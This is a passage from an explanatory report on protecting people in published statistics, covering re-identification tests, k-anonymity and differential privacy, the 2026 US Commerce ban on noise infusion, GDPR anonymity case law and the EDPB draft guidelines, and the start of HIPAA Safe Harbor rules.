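A publisher can also have people try to identify individuals in its data before release. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes a test at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which had swapped some households between areas in the data to protect their privacy. Eighteen people, nearly all of them staff, each spent about three and a half hours with a laptop with internet access and unpublished tables for an area of their choice, usually where they lived. Some areas had as few as 100 residents.

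The testers claimed to have identified someone more than 50 times, and about 45 percent of these claims were correct. All but one concerned people they said they knew. Claims about themselves or their families were correct 61 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for neighbours. The only claim that started from information on the internet was wrong, and very few testers learned anything new about anyone.

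The ONS wanted most claims to be wrong so that nobody could trust a match, and the tables narrowly met that standard. But when testers were 60 to 79 percent confident in a claim, they were right two-thirds of the time. The test also provided little evidence about reconstruction, because testers received only one or two tables from each group of similar ones and had only half a day.

A test on survey records was less reassuring. The ONS was considering whether to publish as open data files that only researchers who had accepted licence conditions could use. In *End User Licence to Open Government Data*, Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016) tried to find the records of 50 people in each of two files, the Labour Force Survey and the Living Costs and Food Survey. They knew that all 100 people were in the files and had their addresses, as well as the names of those in the Labour Force Survey.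 They spent about three hours searching the web for information on each person.

In the Labour Force Survey, the researchers correctly matched 6 of the 50 people from public information, and 14 after buying commercial data. Every match in which they had high confidence was correct. In the other survey, they made only 2 correct matches at first, but adding a seemingly harmless code for neighbourhood type raised the number to 18.

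These rates assume the intruder knows that the target took part in the survey. Each survey covered less than 1 percent of the population, so even at the 28 percent success rate for the Labour Force Survey, the chance of finding a random resident would be below 0.3 percent. Elliot and colleagues consider the higher figure more relevant to open data, because many respondents probably have someone in their lives who knows they took part.

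### The missing evidence of harm

Eleven of the 14 attacks in the 2011 review were by researchers, two provided evidence for court cases, and one was by journalists. None was by someone trying to exploit the people identified, which sceptics see as a sign that the danger is mostly theoretical.

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, and Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF argued that press reports overstated what re-identification research had found. The computer scientists Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied in *No silver bullet* that there was no evidence that de-identification works, in theory or in practice. On the blog Freedom to Tinker, Narayanan called attempts to measure the success of de-identification unscientific. ITIF (2014) compared Narayanan and Felten with sceptics who had doubted that people would ever fly.

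The comparison with flight is not evidence. Narayanan and Felten also go too far, because the ONS tests show that some data withstands some attacks. But one verified match proves that a file exposes someone, whereas a failed attack shows only that one attacker, with certain information and limited time, did not succeed.

El Emam and colleagues define the overall risk as the chance that someone attempts re-identification multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Tests measure only the chance of success, so the lack of known harm matters mainly as evidence about how often people try. El Emam and colleagues argue that a low chance of success deters attackers. That argument is less convincing now that an AI agent can make an attempt for a few dollars, when each one used to take hours of skilled work.

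They also acknowledge that successful attackers may have reasons to keep quiet. They mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. A borrower who lost a loan this way would probably never learn why. Blackmail is more likely to come to light, because some victims go to the police. The lack of reports is some evidence that criminals rarely use published data for blackmail, but it is very weak evidence about lenders, insurers and employers.

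Re-identification has caused some documented harm. Swiss convicts suffered enough after others re-identified them that they asked to change their names.

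## Protection methods and the US ban on added noise

Publishers can protect people by leaving out detail or by making random changes to the data. The US Census Bureau has long done both, but its parent department, Commerce, banned the random changes in June 2026. How much the ban matters depends on what protection each method can guarantee.

### Coarsening and suppression

Coarsening means publishing data in less detail, for example by giving age bands instead of ages or rounding counts to the nearest five. Suppression means withholding some values. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Desfontaines gives the example of an agency that withholds any count below five.

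The figures that remain are true, if sometimes vague, and users can see what is missing. But neither method limits what outsiders can work out, because they can compare the published figures with each other and with what they already know. A former Census Bureau economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, gives the example of breweries. If a county has one brewery, the published number of brewery workers is that firm's headcount. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many people the other employs.

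Withholding the sensitive figure is often not enough. Suppose a table lists 40 brewery workers in one county, 25 in a second and 5 in a third, which has a single brewery, and gives the total of 70. If the agency withholds only the 5, anyone can recover it by subtracting 40 and 25 from 70. The agency must also withhold a harmless figure, such as the 25.

Rounding has a similar weakness. Suppose a clinic publishes how many of its patients have HIV, rounded to the nearest five. The figure is 10 in March and 15 in April, and the only change in between is that one new patient joined. The true number must have gone from 12 to 13, so the new patient has HIV.

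Dinur and Nissim's theorem also applies to rounding, because it depends only on the size of the errors, not their cause. Rounding to the nearest five changes each count by at most 2, so an attacker with a rounded count for every possible group would be wrong about at most 8 people.

Some agencies round at random instead. A count of 13 becomes 15 three times in five and 10 twice in five, so the published figure averages 13. This would have protected the clinic's new patient, since 12 and 13 can both become 15. But a true 10 always stays 10, so anyone who sees a published 15 still knows that the count is at least 11.

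### k-anonymity

Sweeney's k-anonymity sets a target for coarsening by requiring each record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k−1 others. The table of eight hospital stays reaches k = 2 if the hospital replaces birth dates with decades of birth and drops the last digit of the postcode.

| Stays | Born | Sex | Postcode | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1950s | F | 904* | Hip fracture, pneumonia |
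| 3, 4 | 1950s | M | 904* | Heart attack, type 2 diabetes |
| 5, 6 | 1980s | F | 904* | Depression, depression |
| 7, 8 | 1980s | M | 904* | Appendicitis, kidney stones |

Matching this table against the electoral roll no longer singles anyone out. Tom fits stays 3 and 4, so his colleague can't tell whether he had a heart attack or diabetes. k-anonymity guarantees only that an attacker who knows nothing but the quasi-identifiers can't narrow the search to fewer than k records.

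The table meets the standard but still reveals Anna's diagnosis, because both patients in her group had depression.

The usual repair, called l-diversity, requires several different diagnoses in each group. If the hospital also deletes the sex column, Anna's group grows to four patients, two of whom had depression. But an acquaintance who knows that she had no operation can rule out appendicitis, which raises the chance that she had depression to two in three.

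A second release can also undo the protection. Suppose Tom's insurer publishes its own 2-anonymous table, in which his group contains one case of diabetes and one of asthma. Someone who knows that Tom is in both tables can learn his diagnosis by finding the one that appears in both of his groups. Both publishers met the standard, and neither could have found the problem by checking its own table.

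The publisher also has to guess which columns an attacker might know, which is feasible for three demographic fields but not for thirty years of medical bills. Coarsening such a file until every patient's record resembled another's would leave little for researchers to use.

### Record swapping and synthetic data

In record swapping, an agency exchanges some records between areas before making its tables. According to Desfontaines, the Census Bureau mainly used this method for the censuses from 1990 to 2010. The 37-year-old Asian woman, for example, lives on a mostly white block. If the Bureau swaps her household with a white household of the same size nearby, the tables show the right number of residents on both blocks but place her on the wrong one. An outsider who finds a matching record can't be sure it is hers.

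Swapping gives no formal guarantee of protection. How well it protects people depends on how many households the agency swaps, and in 2010 the Bureau swapped too few to stop its own researchers from reconstructing and identifying records. Swapping more would have protected more people but recorded more of them in the wrong place. The errors fall mostly on people who differ from their neighbours, because agencies choose their households for swapping. Users can't correct for the errors because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret.

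To make synthetic data, an agency fits a statistical model to the real records and publishes artificial records drawn from the model. It can replace whole records or only the sensitive columns. An artificial record describes no real person, but a model that follows the data closely may reproduce someone with rare characteristics almost exactly. A looser model loses relationships that its designers did not include, so a researcher who finds no link between an occupation and an illness can't tell whether the link is missing from the population or only from the model. Some agencies therefore let researchers use synthetic data to write their programs, which the agency then runs on the real records.

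### Differential privacy

In 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim's theorem, Nissim, Cynthia Dwork and two colleagues proposed a limit on how much published figures can reveal about any one person. A publishing procedure M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person and every set S of possible results. In other words, no result may be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it, or the other way round. The smaller epsilon is, the less the results can depend on anyone. Because the definition is about probabilities, a procedure can meet it only by using chance, usually by adding random noise.

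The noise added to a count can be an integer k drawn with probability (1 − a)/(1 + a) · a^|k|, where a = e^(−ε). Suppose three patients in a region have a rare disease and the agency sets ε at 0.5. The table shows the probability of each published figure with all three patients in the data and with one of them left out.

| Published count | True count 3 | True count 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 8.4% | 13.9% |
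| 0 | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| 6 or more | 13.9% | 8.4% |

In every row, the larger probability is 1.65 times the smaller, and 1.65 is e^0.5. Someone who reads a published 3 therefore has only slightly more reason than before to believe there is a third patient. The noise makes the published count less accurate, and the agency publishes the true count only about one time in four. The same noise would hardly matter for a count of 3,000, because the published figure would be off by more than 5 only 6 percent of the time.

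The definition also limits how far an attacker's suspicions can rise. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that Anna is in an addiction clinic's data. After the clinic publishes its figures, the attacker can update those odds with Bayes's rule, multiplying them by the probability of the figures if she is in the data divided by their probability if she is not. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε. At ε = 1, the cap is 2.72, so the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of 2.7 percent.

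The limit set by differential privacy holds whatever else the attacker knows and whatever anyone publishes later. None of the other methods offers this. An agency can also fit a synthetic data model under differential privacy, and the same limit then applies to the artificial records.

Differential privacy does not prevent conclusions about groups, such as the bank's conclusions about its loan applicants. The limit is also weaker for families, rising from e^ε for one person to e^(4ε) for a household of four in the same dataset.

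The epsilons of separate releases add up. Ten tables at ε = 0.5 each have a combined epsilon of 5, at which a 1 percent suspicion can rise to 60 percent. An agency that wants to publish many detailed tables has to add a lot of noise to each or accept a large combined epsilon. According to a Census Bureau brief on the 2020 census, less noise in one set of results, such as the number of people aged 37 in a tract, requires more noise in others.

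### The 2020 census

The Census Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress, but it did add noise to the local tables that states use to draw voting districts. It announced an epsilon of 19.61 for the local tables, with 17.14 for those about people and 2.47 for those about housing. It used a variant of differential privacy in which the epsilon limit can fail with a tiny probability. Later tables from the same census added to the total epsilon.

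At ε = 17.14, the cap on the ratio is about 28 million. A 1 percent suspicion could rise to 99.9996 percent, and a suspicion of one in a million to more than 96 percent. Taken literally, the formal bound gives residents almost no protection, and critics can fairly ask what privacy was gained for the lost accuracy.

Defenders reply that the bound describes a worst case. The epsilon is a total over many tables and several levels of geography, and an attacker would have to combine all of them perfectly to get near the limit. Desfontaines writes that the Bureau tried several ways to stop the reconstruction attack, that differential privacy kept the statistics most useful, and that the Bureau did not choose its settings for their provable guarantees. If so, the case for the 2020 settings rests mainly on tests against known attacks, the same kind of evidence that agencies offer for older methods.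 The formal accounting still lets an agency compare settings and add up the risk from successive releases.

Mathematics can't determine which epsilon is acceptable. Nick Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, argues that the choice is a policy decision about how much risk to accept, although Bureau staff long presented it as technical. Hart is president of the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of data in government.

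Most public opposition concerned accuracy. Early tests convinced many users that the district data would be unusable, and Alabama sued to block the new system. The case was eventually dropped, and states drew their maps with the noisy data, according to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the release of new census results. A court ruled that it was too late, and the group has since refiled its case against a different statistical technique.

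### What the order bans

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) took effect on 4 June 2026 and covers statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarsening the preferred method for all of them. The agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a statistic's accuracy or usability. The order bans noise infusion, which it defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries.

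The order does not mention swapping or synthetic data, but the Census Bureau decided that both count as noise. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* confirms that it will rely solely on coarsening and suppression. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director, explained that the academic literature and the Bureau itself had long classed swapping as noise. This is consistent with the Bureau's handbook *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census*, which dates the use of noise to the 1990 census.

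Hart reports that the Bureau's internal rules, updated in July, still let staff use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, run simulations or help outside researchers develop programs. Staff may not use it as the final protection for published statistics, as the American Community Survey has done for some sensitive attributes. They may still use random rounding with case-by-case approval, except for the 2030 census. The principle behind this distinction is hard to see, since random rounding also changes counts by chance.

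The ban applies only to new products, so the 2020 census tables stay as they are. Outside researchers who work with confidential records in the Bureau's secure research centres may still publish results with noise, under a disclaimer that the views are their own.

Before the order, a Census Bureau working group was comparing ways to protect block population counts in the 2030 census. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists ten candidates, including suppression, forms of rounding, three versions of swapping, synthetic data and adding noise to individual records. The order rules out at least five of them.

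### The case for the ban and against it

The department says it aims to give the public accurate and objective information. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said in August that the Bureau should publish roughly what it collects. Officials also argue that users can see and allow for the effects of coarsening and suppression more easily than those of noise.

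That argument is strong against swapping, because the Bureau kept the swap rate secret. It is weaker against differential privacy, because an agency can publish the exact distribution of the noise without reducing the protection, and users can then calculate margins of error.

Whether coarse figures are more accurate than noisy ones depends on how people use them. Suppose each of 100 blocks has two residents over 85. If the counts are rounded to the nearest five, every block shows zero, and a mapmaker who combines the blocks into a new district gets zero instead of 200. With the noise from the rare disease example, individual counts would often be wrong, but the errors would largely cancel, and the sum would usually fall between 145 and 255. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) also argues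 that newer methods are often more accurate than rounding.

The 2020 system kept only part of this advantage. It did not allow negative counts, so its smallest counts were too high on average, and the errors did not cancel as neatly as in the example. The department could have addressed this by changing how the Bureau processes noisy counts, without banning noise.

Critics mainly object that the law still requires confidentiality. The order does not override any statute, and officials said in August that they still regard reconstructing and re-identifying people's responses as unacceptable. Without noise, the Bureau can meet that requirement only by publishing less. Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that the data for voting districts would have to be completely redesigned and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable.

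Small places could lose the most published data. The Association of Public Data Users notes that 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and that even county figures may be hard to publish for places that small. Desfontaines expects future statistics to be either useless compared with past ones or incredibly unsafe.

The Economic Innovation Group's economist is more sympathetic to the department's aim. In nearly 17 years at the Bureau, he often saw agencies hold back more than the law required. In 2022, for example, the Bureau proposed to round wages and hide more locations in a monthly survey of households, then dropped the plan within the year after users objected. But he argues that banning a method while leaving the confidentiality laws unchanged will lead to less published data. He also notes that the ban covers a simpler kind of noise, used for decades with little controversy,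 in which the Bureau multiplies each firm's employment by a random number close to one before adding up local business statistics.

The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticises the order for taking effect immediately, without public comment, and for overriding the agencies' technical expertise. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

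### Effects so far

The Bureau set out its plans for the main products in August.

| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Trial data for public comment in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| Other household surveys | New risk assessments and new methods |
| County Business Patterns | Search for an alternative to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
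| Most economic indicators | No change, as they already use suppression |
| Employer–household data | Noise continues until states revise their agreements |

The last row describes a side effect of older contracts, under which roughly a dozen states supply unemployment insurance records on condition that the Bureau adds noise to the results.

The first visible effect was on the American Community Survey, the Bureau's main source of yearly local figures on income, housing and health insurance. On 4 August the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 results. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, attributed the delay directly to the order and urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve it.

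The Bureau published the one-year estimates on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with small counts with the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that data had disappeared. This is mildly reassuring, but the one-year estimates cover only areas with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few tables, which need the least protection. The survey has also only begun to change its methods.

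The five-year estimates will be a harder test, because they combine five years of answers to cover even the smallest towns and neighbourhoods. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards publishing them in January 2027. Hart reports that the first five-year file to comply fully with the order is due in 2029.

Accounts differ on whether the Bureau will stop publishing some data. Hart, who attended a session with Bureau leaders on 2 August, understood them to say that no product would end because of the order. According to other attendees' notes from the same session, cited in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), officials confirmed that entire datasets would be dropped. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a product can keep its name after losing many of its tables.

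The order may also affect which questions the government asks. The Association of Public Data Users says the order has been used to justify removing some demographic questions from the decennial census. Leaving out a question protects people more thoroughly than any method of publication, but it also leaves everyone, including the government, without the answers.

The Bureau plans to use public comments on the trial data in its 2028 decisions about the 2030 census. Officials have not explained how they will measure the risk that remains after coarsening and suppression, now that they can't add up epsilons. A new administration could revoke the order before the census, though by then the Bureau would have spent years preparing without noise.

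## When the GDPR treats published data as anonymous

Under the GDPR, data is anonymous if it falls outside the Article 4(1) definition of personal data, which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, describes when someone is identifiable. The assessment has to cover all the means of identification that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. The regulation does not list columns to delete or set a minimum group size. Most disputes are about whose means count and how unlikely identification has to be.

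### Two questions

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable.

Information can relate to someone through its content, as a medical record does, or through its purpose, as when a tax office uses a house's value to tax the owner. It can also relate to someone through its effect, as when location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes shows when a driver takes a break.

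The EDPB notes that totals can relate to individuals too, if someone can work out one person's figure by subtracting one total from another.

Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, the description "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" may fit only one person.

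### What the Court of Justice has added

The German politician Patrick Breyer objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. Because a visitor's address could change with each connection, the government could not identify the visitor from it, but the visitor's internet provider could. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the Court of Justice held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had legal means of obtaining the provider's information, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. The information needed to identify someone does not all have to be held by one party. Under the ruling, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

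*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release about a Greek scientist whom the EU's anti-fraud office accused of misusing a research grant. The release left out her name but described her and the grant. A lower court held that readers could not reasonably identify her from it. The Court of Justice disagreed, because identifying someone indirectly always involves combining the text with other information. It also found that the law sets no conditions on who must be able to identify the person, so identification by an investigative journalist counts.

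Under the GDPR, the Melbourne officials' argument that an attacker would need extra information would fail unless that information was very hard to get.

The most recent of the main cases, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the agency invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key linking codes to names. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

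The Court held that pseudonymised data is not personal for everyone in every case. If Deloitte could neither undo the codes nor otherwise identify the commenters, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal for the SRB. The SRB still had to inform the commenters of who would receive their data, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and the data was personal for the SRB at that point.

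The judgment builds on *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (2023), a case about vehicle identification numbers. The EDPB reads the two judgments to mean that data becomes personal even for a holder who cannot identify anyone if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it on and it cannot be ruled out that the recipient could identify people.

### The Board's draft guidelines

The EDPB adopted its draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The draft would update an opinion that the EDPB's predecessor issued in 2014. It may still change and does not bind the Court of Justice, but the authorities that enforce the GDPR wrote it together.

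The draft follows the Court in requiring that the likelihood of identification be insignificant rather than zero. An attacker does not need to be certain of a match, only confident enough to treat the person differently. By that standard, it would probably matter little whether Sweeney's match for Governor Weld was two-thirds or 85 percent likely to be right.

The possible attackers include partners, neighbours, rogue employees, journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. A publisher need not consider all of them every time, but it must consider what they could do with help. If a business partner lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, the EDPB counts that skill among the partner's means.

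Publishers often argue that nobody would bother to re-identify people in their data. The EDPB warns against relying on this, because motives are hard to establish and can change, and because identification may also happen by accident or under outside pressure. It does allow a publisher to weigh what an attacker would gain against the cost and risk of trying. El Emam and colleagues, by contrast, multiply the chance that an attempt would succeed by the chance that anyone makes one. Under the draft, a low estimate of the chance of an attempt does little to excuse a high chance of success.

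A legal ban on re-identification can help data qualify as anonymous, because the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law. Evidence such as poor enforcement, gains that outweigh the risk of punishment, or earlier breaches in comparable situations can defeat that assumption. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company wants to give a public authority data that only the company's files could link to individuals. The authority would not break into the company's servers, so the data is anonymous for the authority. But criminals abroad have hacked similar companies, and they could both intercept the data and steal the files. The company therefore has to improve its security before it can treat the data as anonymous.

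The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as a legal prohibition, even if it binds the parties, because they can revise or ignore it. Contracts can only supplement technical protection.

The protection also has to work for every person in the file, so the invented health agency with 10,000 patients could not rely on its low average risk. If an outsider could identify the 50 patients with unique combinations, the agency would have to treat the whole file as personal data for as long as it handled all the records together. It could remove the 50 records and assess the rest, but researchers would lose data on the most unusual patients.

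The EDPB makes an exception for attackers who cannot tell when they are right. If someone estimates the salaries of all employees in a large organisation and gets only one right, without knowing which, it does not count this as a successful attack. The exception would not cover tables like those from the 2010 US census, because an outsider could see which blocks had only one solution.

Data that passes the test today may fail it later, as attack methods improve and more information about people becomes available. The data is then personal again, and anyone who processes it must comply with the GDPR. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice. Reassessment is less useful for open data because the publisher cannot recall it.

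The EDPB considers time and cost only a minor obstacle to most known attacks, many of which run on ordinary computers. It expects AI, and especially AI agents, to make attacks cheaper and to speed up the search for scattered public information. The experiments by Lermen and colleagues support this, although they involved users of an online forum, not patients or litigants. If an attempt costs $1 to $4, as it did in those experiments, a publisher will find it hard to argue that it takes disproportionate effort. The attempt may still fail if nothing on the web matches the published data.

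### Why open publication changes the answer

The ruling in *EDPS v SRB* helps an agency that sends data to a known recipient. If a hospital gives coded records to an independent research institute that cannot identify anyone and does not pass the records on, they may be anonymous for the institute. The hospital must still treat them as personal data.

A publisher of open data does not know who will use it. The EDPB notes that when data is public, anybody may be able to get it by means reasonably likely to be used, and the same is true of public information that an attacker might combine with it. The publisher therefore has to ask whether the best-informed person who might look could identify someone. For most patients, that person is a family member, a colleague or an insurer. The relative test still applies, but it does little to help the publisher treat the data as anonymous.

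Another of the EDPB's examples shows that whether data is anonymous can depend on who has access to it. A research institute holds a table of patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. No patient has a unique combination of the first three, but someone who knows that a particular patient is in the table could still learn the diagnosis, as Anna's acquaintance did. The institute keeps the table under strong security and considers the risk from leaks and hackers as well as its own staff. It concludes that friends and relatives, who might know who took part, are extremely unlikely to obtain the table, so it can leave them out of the assessment. If the institute put the same table online, friends and relatives could download it, and the data could become personal.

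Legal bans on re-identification also protect an open file less well than one with restricted access. A ban in one country does not bind a reader in another, and a publisher can't monitor how people use a file if it doesn't know who has it. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so it would not prohibit a neighbour from looking someone up out of curiosity. Terms of use on a download page are at best a contract with the people who download the file.

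Some open data can still count as anonymous under the GDPR, because the publisher may be able to show that identifying people would take information nobody is likely to have. The EDPB suggests the example of answers to an opinion survey, if the file contains no demographic details that could be traced back to a respondent. Large, well-separated totals, such as Sydney's counts of card uses, are also much easier to defend as anonymous than individuals' histories.

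Data that is personal for the agency that published it may be anonymous for someone who downloads it and can't identify anyone. The downloader's position could change if they pass the file to someone who can identify people. It is less clear how this works when the second person could have downloaded the file anyway, and the three main judgments do not settle it.

Before publishing, an agency also needs a legal basis for anonymising personal data, because anonymisation is itself a use of that data. It should document the process and its tests, and tell people that it will use their data this way. The EDPB adds that organisations should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people in it are still identifiable.

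### Italy's fine on IQVIA

In its *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the Italian subsidiary of IQVIA, an American health data company, €7 million. The company had built a database from the records of about a million patients of 800 family doctors and used it for studies, including some for drug companies. It maintained that the data was anonymous.

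According to Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, IQVIA commissioned an add-on to the practice software that all the doctors used, which extracted patient records and sent them to the company. In return, IQVIA paid for the doctors' software subscriptions. The Garante held IQVIA responsible from the moment the data left each doctor's computer, not only once it was in the company's own database.

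According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, IQVIA's records included a persistent code that allowed the company to follow each patient over time, along with year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, concluded that someone could single out patients and potentially re-identify them with reasonably available means. It also found that IQVIA lacked a proper legal basis, had not informed patients adequately, had not set appropriate retention limits and had not assessed the risks as the GDPR requires. imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) reports that some of the data went back to 2001.

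The database also contained directly identifying information, such as names, tax codes and addresses, on about 3,370 patients (roughly one in 300), and health data for about 3,080 of them. Under the rule in the draft guidelines, even these few records would make the whole database personal data wherever IQVIA did not handle them separately.

To continue, IQVIA must bring the database into line with the GDPR within 120 days, or the doctors must anonymise the records themselves under safeguards the Garante has specified. The company has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

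IQVIA never put this database online, and it gave its clients aggregated reports. The finding therefore applies more strongly to publishers of open data, who can't cite any restriction on access. Australia's medical billing data had much the same features.

In an earlier, separate case, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million on 26 May 2026, mainly because it had not respected safeguards for two health databases, according to CNIL's *Health data* (2026). One of the databases drew on about 14,000 pharmacies. *CNIL Fines IQVIA EUR 5 Million Over Health Data* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that IQVIA cited the SRB judgment in its defence, but CNIL still fined it.

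### Is the test too demanding?

Lawyers have criticised the Garante for finding people identifiable without explaining how anyone would identify them. In 2023 it ruled against THIN, another company that collected doctors' records. Mondaq's *Did I really anonymize that data* argues that Recital 26 requires considering objective factors such as cost and time, but that the Garante named none that would have allowed THIN to re-identify the patients.

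It is fair to expect a regulator to explain how people could be re-identified. A company cannot fix a weakness that the regulator hasn't described, and saying that someone could probably re-identify people does not assess the means of doing so. In the IQVIA case, the Australian evidence at least makes the conclusion plausible, because Culnane and colleagues probably identified a few patients in similar records using public facts.

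A wider objection is that the framework is too demanding. A publisher has to consider everyone who might obtain the data, including criminals, estimate what each could find out, protect even the most unusual person in the file, and keep reviewing the risk as technology changes. Even the EDPB admits that comparing the capabilities of different holders can be quite complex, especially when a publisher doesn't know what information they have. A town council with no statistician may decide it is safer to publish nothing, and the public then loses useful data that posed little risk.

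The draft does not require organisations that assessed their data under the 2014 opinion to start again. They can also choose a simplified approach, which uses three technical criteria to test whether identification is possible at all, regardless of who holds the data. If it isn't, the data is anonymous. This approach may treat some anonymous data as personal, but the EDPB stresses that it is a convenience and not a stricter legal standard.

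The objection is stronger for data that an agency shares with a few trusted recipients than for open data. A hospital that sends records to one institute under tight security may have to do a lot of work to analyse unlikely leaks. For an open file, most of the burden comes from the agency's decision to give everybody access. The agency can avoid much of the analysis by publishing less detail or restricting access, but the people in the file can't undo a release.

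### The dispute over the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package's aim as cutting businesses' compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029.

Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. This part would write the SRB judgment into law. But the text would also provide that information does not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. That goes further than the Court, which treats data as personal for a holder likely to pass it to such a recipient.

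The second part would matter more for open data. A portal that republishes other agencies' files usually can't identify anyone in them. Under the existing definition, it has to consider whether its readers can. Under the Commission's text, it could argue that the files were anonymous in its hands even if its readers could identify people in them. An agency that publishes its own records would gain less, because it normally keeps the originals and can identify people itself.

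The member states rejected the change. The Council, which represents them, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes the amendment as clarifying what pseudonymisation means.

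Although the Council kept the definition, Rudl (2026) argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that its position still weakens data protection, partly through separate rules on training AI with personal data.

Members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments by October, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. Some would strengthen protection and others would weaken it. The site gave the Greens +17, and the Socialists and the Left +12 each, but these scores cover all the amendments, not just those on the definition.

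The definition cannot change until Parliament and the Council agree on a common text. Until then, publishers have to apply the current definition as the Court has interpreted it.

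## Legal standards in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

The GDPR leaves each publisher to judge whether people in its data are still identifiable. In the UK and Australia, as in the EU, this depends on whether someone could identify them in practice. American hospitals and health insurers can instead follow a checklist or rely on an expert. US census law has a stricter rule.

### HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers

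HIPAA, a US health insurance law of 1996, led to a privacy rule that restricts how hospitals, doctors, health insurers and their contractors use patients' information. The rule does not restrict de-identified data. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US health department, describes two ways for data to qualify. Under the simpler one, called Safe Harbor, the data holder removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to patients and their relatives, employers and household members. Most are direct identifiers, such as names, email addresses, social security numbers and fingerprints, but the list also covers some quasi-identifiers:

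- Dates such as birth, admission and discharge keep only the year. Everyone over 89 goes into a single group, "90 or older".
- Places smaller than a state disappear, except for the first three digits of the ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Otherwise the holder replaces the digits with 000, which applied to 17 areas after the 2000 census.
- Any other unique number, characteristic or code disappears. The holder may add its own code for tracing records back, but may not derive it from information about the patient.

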